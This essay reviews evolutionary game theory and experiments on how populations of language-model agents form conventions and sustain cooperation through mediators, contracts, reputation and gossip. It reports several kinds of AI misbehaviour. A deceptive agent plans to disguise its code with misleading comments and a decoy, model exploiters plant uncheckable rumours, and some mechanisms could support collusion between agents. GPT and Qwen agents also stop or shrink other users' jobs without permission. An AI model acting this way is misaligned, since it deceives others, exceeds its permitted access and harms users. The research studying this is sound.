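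### The stag hunt

The stag hunt shows how one convention displaces another. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets a payoff of 4. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

If a share x of a large population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns 4x on average and a hare hunter earns 3. Stag hunting therefore spreads only when x is above 75%. From any lower share, the population ends up hunting hare, although everyone would earn 1 more if they all hunted stag. Hare hunting, the safer but poorer convention, has a basin of attraction (the set of starting points that lead to it) three times as large as stag hunting's.

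A designer could shrink that basin by compensating stag hunters whose partners hunt hare. If a lone stag hunter received 2 instead of 0, stag would spread from any share above 50%, and a payoff of 2.5 would lower that threshold to 33%. The compensation would be temporary, since no one hunts stag alone once everyone hunts stag.

### What rare mistakes select

A population that never makes mistakes stays in whichever convention it reaches first. If agents occasionally pick the wrong action, enough mistakes may coincide to push it across the dividing line. Suppose that ten agents each choose the best response to how all ten played in the last round, but sometimes do the opposite by mistake:

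| Change of convention | Mistakes needed in one round | Average wait if 10% of choices are mistakes | Average wait if 1% are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From stag to hare** | 3 | 14 rounds | 8,800 rounds |
| **From hare to stag** | 8 | 2.7 million rounds | 230 trillion rounds |

As mistakes become rarer, the population takes longer to abandon either stag or hare, but the delay grows far more for hare. In the long run, the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare.

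The economist Peyton Young proved a general version of this in 1993, as did Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob in a separate paper. *Evolutionary games on graphs* summarises the result for games with two strategies and two stable conventions, where only the risk-dominant convention survives in the long run as mistakes become very rare. A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. Hare is risk-dominant here because it earns 3 against such an opponent, while stag earns 2. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) applies the same method to risk-sensitive agents, determining which convention survives by comparing how hard each is to escape.

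In a large population, though, a change of convention can take a very long time. With 100 agents instead of ten, leaving the stag convention takes 26 mistakes in one round. Even if 10% of choices are mistakes, the average wait is about 240,000 rounds. The convention a large population starts with may therefore matter more than the one Young's result favours.

The result also depends on how agents revise their behaviour. According to *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021), agents on a ring who usually choose the best response to their neighbours end up with the risk-dominant convention, but some rules of imitation favour the one with the higher payoff. Imitation could do this if, for example, agents meet in random pairs and everyone copies whoever earned the most in the last round. If two agents hunt stag by mistake and happen to meet, they earn 4 each, more than any hare hunter,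 so everybody switches to stag. To reverse this, at least one hunter in every pair would have to make a mistake in the same round.

Miękisz shows in *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* that when players are paired at random, the long-run convention can depend on both population size and the rate of mistakes. So a designer who controls how agents copy one another has some influence over which convention lasts, even without changing payoffs.

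### Conventions among language models

In the naming game, unlike the stag hunt, all the conventions are equally good. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had populations of 24 language-model agents play it in random pairs. Each agent picked a name from a list of ten letters, which was shuffled for every choice. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a population.

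Every population settled on a single name. With three of the four models, this happened by about round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

The names didn't win equally often. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. The last two columns below give the number of committed agents, which always use the rival name, that it took to overturn an established convention:

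| Model | Agents that chose M before any interaction | Populations that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3** | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| **Llama 3.1** | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| **Llama 2** | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

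Agents with no history were close to neutral, yet both Llama 3 models settled on M every time. (Claude's 26 to 14 split is weaker evidence of a bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.) The bias comes from how agents react to past interactions, so testing a single agent with no history would not reveal it. A Llama 3.1 agent that played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, goes back to M 85% of the time, while one that failed with Q and then M goes back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, 56% of choices are M, and each success with M makes the next one more likely.

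Chance matters less in larger populations. Flint et al. simulated agents whose choices followed probabilities extracted from four models. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest populations shown and all of them in the largest. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. In some of these cases, the losing word would also have been stable if every agent had started with it, but populations without a history never reached it.

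*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) also examines whether agreement among models reflects reasoning, a shared bias or luck. It finds that the crossover between regimes depends on population size, how much agents can communicate and how strongly they adapt.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that models may be reproducing naming experiments from their training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer that they chose a standard experiment so that they could compare the results with theory and with people. A model also couldn't learn which letter to pick from reading about the experiment, and biased conventions still formed when the names were random six-character strings.

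In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), ten of twelve small open models formed conventions, but some did so suspiciously fast. In five models, the agents matched in all of the first twenty interactions, choosing the first name in a list that every agent saw in the same order. When each agent saw the list in its own order, the agents still settled on the same name, but agreement took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. The agents in these models therefore shared a favourite name from the start but still had to negotiate, which the common order had hidden.

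### Committed minorities

In the table above, the number of committed agents needed ranges from none to two thirds of the population. Llama 3.1 populations that started with everyone on Q moved to M without any committed agents. The comparison between models is only rough, because Llama 3 played in larger populations with a shorter memory and had only three runs per experiment. In a well-known experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

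A minority can succeed because agents see only a small sample of what others do. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever name most of its last five partners used. If 10% of a large population is committed to a new name, only about 1% of the others use it at any moment, since few of them have had at least three partners out of five who used it. If the committed share is above about 17%, enough ordinary agents adopt the new name to spread it further, and everyone switches.

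Real models vary more than this simple rule suggests. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, the smallest minority that displaced the convention was 20% for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three. For two other models, no minority up to 40% was enough.

The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depends on their position in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks where a few hubs had many more contacts than the rest. The median share needed was 3% when committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were scattered at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. By placing a small share of committed agents at the hubs, a designer could spread a better convention or an attacker could spread a worse one.

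Even when no agent is committed, changing who meets whom can change which convention wins. In populations of 100,000 GPT-4o agents, "she" always beat "he" when all agents could meet one another, but "he" always won when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

### Letting selection write the norms

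A designer may not know in advance which conventions a population needs. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, built a system that generates candidate norms and lets selection choose among them. They tested it on simulated cars at a junction. It works in four steps:

1. When two cars collide, the system treats the situation just before the collision as a game and identifies the action that caused it, which here is driving on.
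2. It writes one norm for each way of forbidding that action: to neither car, to the car on the left, to the car on the right, or to both. Each norm goes to a quarter of the cars.
3. It monitors later encounters of the same kind and scores them. A car gets 0 for colliding, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for driving on safely. A norm's payoff against each other norm is an average of past scores, in which recent ones count more.
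4. The norms spread or decline according to the replicator dynamics.

If a car is equally likely to come from either side, the norm on the left earns:

| | Against never give way | Against left car gives way | Against right car gives way | Against always give way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never give way** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| **Left car gives way** | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| **Right car gives way** | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
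| **Always give way** | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When all four norms are equally common, always giving way earns the most, 0.70 on average. But a population of cars that always give way isn't stable, because a car that never gives way earns 1 among them. Once every car follows the same one-sided rule, each earns 0.85 and no other norm earns more than 0.70 against them, so the rule is evolutionarily stable.

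In 1,000 simulations, the left car gave way in 49% of the outcomes and the right car in 51%. The two rules are mirror images, so which one takes over depends on chance early in the simulation. A designer who prefers one rule could give it to more cars at the start, since the more common rule tends to take over.

Cars also always adopted a norm of both giving way where both had to stop to avoid an accident, and cars behind a traffic jam always learned to stop. In about 90% of cases, cars learned to keep their distance from a moving car that might brake. Morales and colleagues then started 100 populations with every car following the evolved norms, and in every round they introduced cars that followed random alternative norms. All 100 populations ended up with the original norms, although rival norms sometimes spread for a few rounds.

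### When the payoffs are wrong

All of this depends on the score of 0.7 for stopping, which Morales and colleagues chose themselves. They also tried other values to represent cars that were in more or less of a hurry:

| Score for stopping safely | What the cars learned | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Never to give way | 0% |
| **0.1–0.3** | To give way in many situations | Up to 80% |
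| **0.7–0.8** | To give way in nearly all situations that required it | Up to 93% |
| **1** | To give way always, so that they stood still indefinitely | 100% |

Someone who judged these norms only by the number of collisions would choose the one that stops traffic altogether.

Some conventions tolerate errors in the designer's payoff estimates much better than others. If stopping is worth s, a car at the junction earns (1 + s)/2 when everyone follows the same one-sided rule. It would earn 0.5 by never giving way and s by always giving way. The rule is therefore stable for any s between 0 and 1, so a designer can predict that drivers will keep to it even if the designer badly misjudges how much of a hurry they are in.

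Keeping a safe distance is more fragile. If the car in front brakes with probability p, driving on earns 1 − p and stopping earns s. Suppose p is 0.5, so driving on earns 0.5. A designer who sets s at 0.7 will expect cars to keep their distance. But if the drivers are in such a hurry that stopping is worth only 0.2 to them, they do better by driving on and will break the norm.

Payoffs can also change after a norm has spread. The system weights each score 80% as much as the next one, so its payoff estimates adjust within a few encounters. But replicator dynamics can only spread norms that some cars still have. If all the alternatives have died out, somebody has to reintroduce them. Even then, a better convention may fail because too few cars follow it, as stag hunting does when less than 75% of the population hunts stag.

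Morales and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't produce norms that serve a goal the agents don't share. For example, cars that don't have the goal of avoiding collisions will never learn to avoid them. They suggest adding sanctions, which would again raise the question of who enforces them.

### Which norms do models bring with them?

Anagnou and Salge object that experiments with fixed payoffs can show that language models can sustain norms, but not which norms they would form on their own. In the naming game, the prompt tells agents how many points a match is worth and to collect as many as possible. Theory has long predicted that such payoffs produce conventions. Most laboratory experiments on people also fix the payoffs, but researchers already know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory. They know very little about the preferences language models bring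 to a situation.

The objection is largely right, but it slightly understates what the naming game shows. The payoffs explain why a population agrees on a name, but Llama 3.1 agents chose M in all 40 runs because of a tendency in the model. Still, a preference for one letter is little evidence of whether a population of agents would come to expect honesty or fair shares from one another.

Anagnou and Salge also doubt that such an agreement is always a norm. Their test is whether repeated runs can lead to different agreements. Above the population sizes that Flint et al. identified, the agreement fails this test, because every population that agrees settles on the same word. The same agreement might therefore count as a norm among 20 agents but not among 20,000.

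Some evidence suggests that models act as if certain things matter to them even when the prompt offers no reward. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment in which models often abandoned a correct answer after several simulated participants all gave the same wrong one. Training to follow instructions reduced this conformity, which suggests that the conformity came from the human text in the models' earlier training. But the other participants were only lines in a prompt and couldn't react to what the model did, so the experiment couldn't show whether a norm would form.

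To find out, researchers would need groups of agents that can affect one another but have no score to maximise. For example, agents instructed only to be helpful could book time on a shared server for different users, and could refuse one another's requests or complain about them. Some groups might come to let urgent jobs go first, while others kept strictly to the order of arrival. Researchers could then remove the ability to refuse or complain and see whether each group's custom disappeared.

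Anagnou and Salge propose two comparisons to help trace where such a custom came from. The first is with a matched group that receives explicit payoffs. The difference could be large, since a single sentence about Claude Haiku 4.5's own payoff almost ended its riskless contributions in Huynh and colleagues' climate game. The second is between versions of the same model before and after fine-tuning, which would show when in training the model acquired the tendency. They also suggest replaying logs from deployed systems while cutting some channels between agents, to test norms that formed without an experimenter's payoffs.

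## Which arrangements between agents keep cooperation stable?

A designer who can't count on agents' values can change the game so that an agent concerned only with its own payoff does best by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four such arrangements: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. All four change only what an agent loses by defecting, leaving agents free to defect and adding no rewards from outside.

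### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tit-for-tat becomes worthwhile when agents play repeatedly with the same partner. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which CoopEval also uses, the strategy works if another round is at least 50% likely. With reputation, an agent instead meets a new partner each round who sees its record, so later partners know if it has cheated.

A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of any agent that hands over its move, following a rule that everyone can see. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both agents delegate to it, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The agent on the left then earns:

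| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

An agent never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and it does better if its partner delegates too. Delegators get the same payoffs as Danielson's reciprocal cooperators, including a payoff of 3 against unconditional cooperators.

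A contract makes agents pay each other according to what they do. Suppose two agents sign a contract under which whoever defects pays the other 2:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| **Defect** | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 |

Under the contract, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting, whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperating the better choice, as would any penalty above 1. The payment goes to the agent that the defector cheated, so the pair's total stays the same, whereas punishment usually reduces it. The contract takes effect only if both agents sign. If either refuses, they play the original game, where two selfish agents earn 1 each, so an agent loses nothing by signing.

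### The theorem and its limit

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can keep cooperation stable in a very wide range of games. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each arrangement has an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. Repetition and reputation also require that further rounds are likely enough. For reputation, the full result needs records that reach back through an agent's partners to their partners, so that others can tell cheating from justified retaliation.

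The proofs all rely on the same threat. Each agent plays its part in the better outcome, and if one deviates, the others return to the old equilibrium. With mediators and contracts, agents also return to it if the group picks a different mediator or an agent refuses the contract.

The theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out other equilibria. If everyone always defects and refuses every contract, no single agent gains by doing anything else, so universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four arrangements.

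Universal defection is easier to escape under some arrangements than others. Suppose a share y of the population delegates to the mediator above and the rest always defect. Delegators earn 2 from each other and 1 from defectors, which averages 1 + y, while defectors earn 1. Delegators therefore spread from any starting share, although very slowly when they are rare. The same holds for agents that sign the contract and defect when a partner refuses it. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, spreads only if it makes up more than 25% of the population, when each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Universal defection is therefore evolutionarily stable against tit-for-tat but not against delegators, provided that a good mediator already exists and takes no fee.

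### Six models, four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides whether to share the returns. The models met in every possible combination three times, except under reputation, where partners change every round. Each model made 8,586 decisions.

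Each agent proposed its own design for a mediator or contract, all of them voted on the proposals, and the agents then decided whether to use the winning design. In the repeated games, agents saw the last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

The table puts payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. All columns except the last describe a population with equal shares of the six models. For the last column, the researchers ran the replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps:

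| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No arrangement** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, long records** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| **Reputation, short records** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
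| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

There is no figure for reputation after selection because calculating one with replicator dynamics requires a separate payoff for each pairing of models. All the models played in one pool with changing partners, which doesn't provide those payoffs.

Without any arrangement, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

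Contracts had the highest average at the start, but repetition beat them in the trust game. Contracts have a practical advantage over mediation because, after signing one, a model only has to recognise that cooperating now earns more. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was clearly their best move. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that one action was best, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

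These scores measure only the players' welfare. CoopEval describes the traveller's dilemma as a game between two sellers who set prices, where the cooperative move is to set the highest price. A score of 1 would then mean a successful cartel, although the models were shown only numbers. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their arrangements could support collusion. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers any outcome that all the players prefer, regardless of its effect on everyone else.

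### Why selection now helps

In the plain prisoner's dilemma, selection lowers the average payoff because defectors earn the most. With the mediator, delegators earn the most, and the average payoff is 1 + y², where y is the share of delegators in the population. It rises from 1 to 2 as they take over.

The effect is stronger in groups. Suppose a mediator contributes to the public good only if all three players delegate, and two of the six models never delegate. If all six models have equal shares of the population, only 30% of groups consist entirely of delegators. Once selection removes those two models, every group does. This probably explains why mediation starts at only 0.47 in the public goods game but still reaches 1.00.

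Tewolde and colleagues also included a stag hunt, where cooperation is stable without any added arrangement. Selection alone raised the average payoff in that game from 3.67 to 5.00.

A high payoff at the start doesn't guarantee that a model survives. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff at the beginning and the second-lowest at the end. A model can benefit from other models' mistakes or generosity for a while, but that benefit disappears as selection removes those models.

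These arrangements don't select for ethical constraints. When GPT-5.2 classified the reasons the models gave, the most common were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. The same models defected in the same games when nothing made cooperation the better strategy for them, so they would presumably defect again if someone removed the mediator. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated without an arrangement. It did badly there because it was too easy to exploit, and it also did badly with a mediator because it too often failed to delegate.

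### No new exploiters, and free enforcement

The replicator dynamics in CoopEval change only the shares of the six models and never introduce a new type. A population that reaches 1.00 has therefore overcome GPT-4o's odd behaviour, but it hasn't been tested against an agent designed to exploit that population.

A simple defector would fail in a population of delegators, where it earns 1 and everyone else earns 2. The mediator's own rule is more vulnerable. When everyone delegates, the rule for an agent that delegates alone is never used, so a mediator that cooperates in that case does as well as one that defects, until a defector arrives and earns 3 from every delegator. If agents keep choosing mediators, the protective half of the rule could disappear unnoticed through drift, as vengefulness does in Axelrod's norms game when nobody breaks the norm. A sample prompt published with CoopEval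 includes a mediator that cooperates for a lone delegator. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the models' proposals made delegating an equilibrium, and the share was lower in the other two games.

Mediators and contracts in CoopEval also charge no fee and never fail. If a mediator charged every delegating agent a fee f, whatever its partner did, delegators would earn 1 + y − f, where y is the share of the population that delegates, and defectors would earn 1. Delegators would then spread only if y exceeded f. With a fee of 0.1, they would need to make up more than 10% of the population, so even a small fee makes universal defection stable against a few delegators.

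Contracts also need someone to collect the payment. If collection succeeds only half the time, a payment of 2 has an expected value of 1, which just cancels the gain from defecting. Larger payments can make up for weak enforcement, but only if the defector has the money and still exists. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people can start and end AI agents at will, so an agent may have no stable reputation and its promises may be worth little. A contract gives an outside authority a record of what the agents agreed, but to collect from a deleted agent, the authority would also need a deposit or a liable owner.

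### A market with exploiters

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, added exploiters deliberately. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods and benefit only from consuming the other two, so they have to barter. An agent pays 1 for each unit it makes and gains 3 from each unit it consumes. It can also accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing. Programs that always do this join the market in rounds 51, 101 and 151, until they make up 16 of 34 agents. The table gives the average earnings of the original agents:

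| | Rounds 1–50, no exploiters | Rounds 151–200, 16 exploiters | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediation** | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| **Agents can drop and add trading partners** | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| **Automatic regulator with fines and suspensions** | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| **Communication only** | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| **Contracts** | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| **Reputation scores** | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
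| **Complaints to a judge, for a fee** | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| **Agents pay to punish each other** | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation did best here too, but contracts did worse than communication alone. An agent had to propose a contract, wait for its partner to sign and then deliver, and the partner could refuse or break the agreement. Agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of 6. The shortfall was largest before any exploiters arrived. By the last 50 rounds, when almost half the agents were exploiters, contracts had caught up with communication alone. Contracts seem to burden agents that would have kept their word anyway, and to become worthwhile only as cheating gets more common.

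Even the market with communication only had an arrangement that could support cooperation, because agents traded with the same seven to nine neighbours for 200 rounds and could see how often each one had cheated. This repetition probably explains why the market did so well even though CoopEval's models almost always defected in single encounters.

Ng and Shen blame the poor result for paid punishment on agents that left the punishing to others. But agents that didn't punish should have earned about as much as agents with communication only. Before there were any exploiters, agents with paid punishment earned 189, while those with communication only earned 318, so the original agents may have spent a lot on punishing each other.

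The researchers then replaced the fixed exploiters with language models and rewrote their instructions six times to find the most damaging attack on the mediated market. The worst attack lowered the original agents' earnings by 13%. In private messages, these exploiters mentioned a real trade, which agents could look up, and added a claim about the partner's motive that nobody could check, for instance that the partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Agents traded less with each other afterwards.

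However, each condition was run only once, and earnings rose 14% under the mildest attack, so a 13% drop may be partly chance. Exploiters also arrived on a schedule and left no copies, so the experiment tests whether a market can withstand them, but not whether they would spread if agents copied whoever earned the most.

### Why reputation did so poorly

In theory, reputation should work about as well as repetition. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a donor game in which no two agents meet twice. Helping takes c from the donor and gives b to the recipient, and agents value each later round at a fraction γ of the one before. If everyone can see what everyone else has done, cooperation can be an equilibrium when

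γ ≥ c/b.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, this is again one half. Selfish agents always defect if only the two agents involved know what happened, or if everybody knows which round is the last.

CoopEval's models cooperated far less under reputation than that result allows. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history, the opposite of what a reputation system needs. Against a partner that had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. The theorem requires long records, but these lowered cooperation further. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models also did better when they saw two past rounds instead of three. This suggests they had trouble interpreting the records, which listed each past match together with the earlier matches of the agents involved.

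Zhu and colleagues got much better results by letting agents gossip. After each encounter, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Before acting, agents read these messages and reflect on their own experience. Across eight models, gossip increased cooperation, and agents gradually stopped helping those who never gave anything. A good-or-bad label couldn't fully replace the messages. Gossip gives readers a judgement along with the facts, so they don't have to work out from a long log whether a defection was justified.

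The experiment also provides evidence on whether reasoning makes models selfish. Models with stronger reasoning cooperated when a good reputation was valuable and withheld help when nothing they did could affect their reputation. Ordinary chat models often cooperated even when it didn't benefit them. Without gossip, the selfish choice was never to help, but GPT-4o Mini helped 36% of the time.

Gossip doesn't remove the limit in CoopEval's theorem, because everyone still defects in equilibrium if recipients lie or donors ignore what they read. Well-known reputation rules can also become unstable when agents observe different things, according to earlier work cited in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, a 2026 paper on how agents can learn to care about their reputation. Suppose A refuses to help B after seeing B cheat. C didn't see B cheat, so C thinks A has wronged a good agent and refuses to help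 A. D, who trusts A, then thinks badly of C. A public message board reduces this problem because everyone reads the same reports.

### Agents that read each other's programs

Software agents, unlike people, can show each other their code. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses a move. The simplest cooperative program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. When everyone uses it in the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2, while a defector earns 1. But the program defects if the other's code has even a single extra space.

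More flexible programs have to understand the code they read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Both figures are well above the two-thirds accuracy that selective cooperators need, although nobody had written these strategies to deceive a reader.

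Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi-K2, an open Chinese model, write programs for three types of agent. One type had instructions to earn as much as possible by cooperative means, one to deceive where that helped, and one simply to maximise its score. In each of ten stages, agents saw their opponent's previous program, wrote a new one and played ten rounds. The researchers put the average payoffs into the replicator dynamics for two games:

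- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.
- In the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and gain 1 for any coin but take 2 from the opponent by picking up a coin of the opponent's colour, the plain score maximisers took over from almost any starting mix.

A stable population of deceivers may be less bad than it sounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents generally moved towards simple versions of tit-for-tat, which are hard to beat, and the deceptive agents didn't earn much more than their opponents. As in CoopEval, no new types of agent could appear.

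It is also unclear how much the open code contributed to cooperation. Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and later relied mainly on past moves. The study has no version in which the code was hidden, so the cooperation may have come from repetition.

One deceptive agent planned to exploit the fact that others would read its program. It had worked out that its opponent always moved predictably, so it decided to simulate the opponent's next move. It planned to disguise this with misleading comments and a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. The finished program left out the decoy but kept bland names for the simulation code, so an opponent could read every line and still not notice what the program was for. Open code also helps only if an agent runs the program it publishes.

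### One agent for each user, or one for all?

Agents can also fail each other without trying to exploit anyone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which every user has their own agent with a single coordinator that serves all the users. The users want different things but share a resource, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. In the merge queue, programmers compete to get their changes into shared code before a deadline. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best achievable result in three of the four settings, with Claude Opus 5 before the slash and Claude Sonnet 5 after it:

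| | One coordinator | Separate agents that can talk |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| **Merge queue** | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| **Clinic** | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the remaining setting, a group order or booking, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

Many of these failures had little to do with the temptation to defect. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the special request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often ordered before reading its messages. A contract that made defection unprofitable wouldn't have helped, because these agents weren't gaining anything by failing.

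Simple rules often helped. When agents could not place an order until they had read all their messages, 73% of the Opus 5 teams that had previously failed honoured the request, compared with 46% when they just tried again. At the clinic, agents had often offered urgent patients a later date or another alternative. Telling agents not to do this, to act on what relatives reported and to book before ending the call raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, above the coordinator's results. Teams sharing the computing budget did better with a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own.

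A coordinator has an unfair advantage in this comparison, because it receives everyone's request directly while separate agents have to pass information on. The users also described their needs honestly. If a coordinator shares out computing time according to how urgent each job sounds, users gain by exaggerating, and anyone who copies successful users will learn to exaggerate too. Paliskara and colleagues didn't test whether this happens. They also note that a shared workspace may have nobody in a position to appoint a leader or set the rules.

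When sharing the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per session. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two sessions, and Opus 5 agents never did. Sessions with such interference usually scored higher than other sessions of the same scenario, because the score measured only the total value of the finished work. An operator who selected agents from the highest-scoring teams could therefore favour agents that interfere with other users' jobs.
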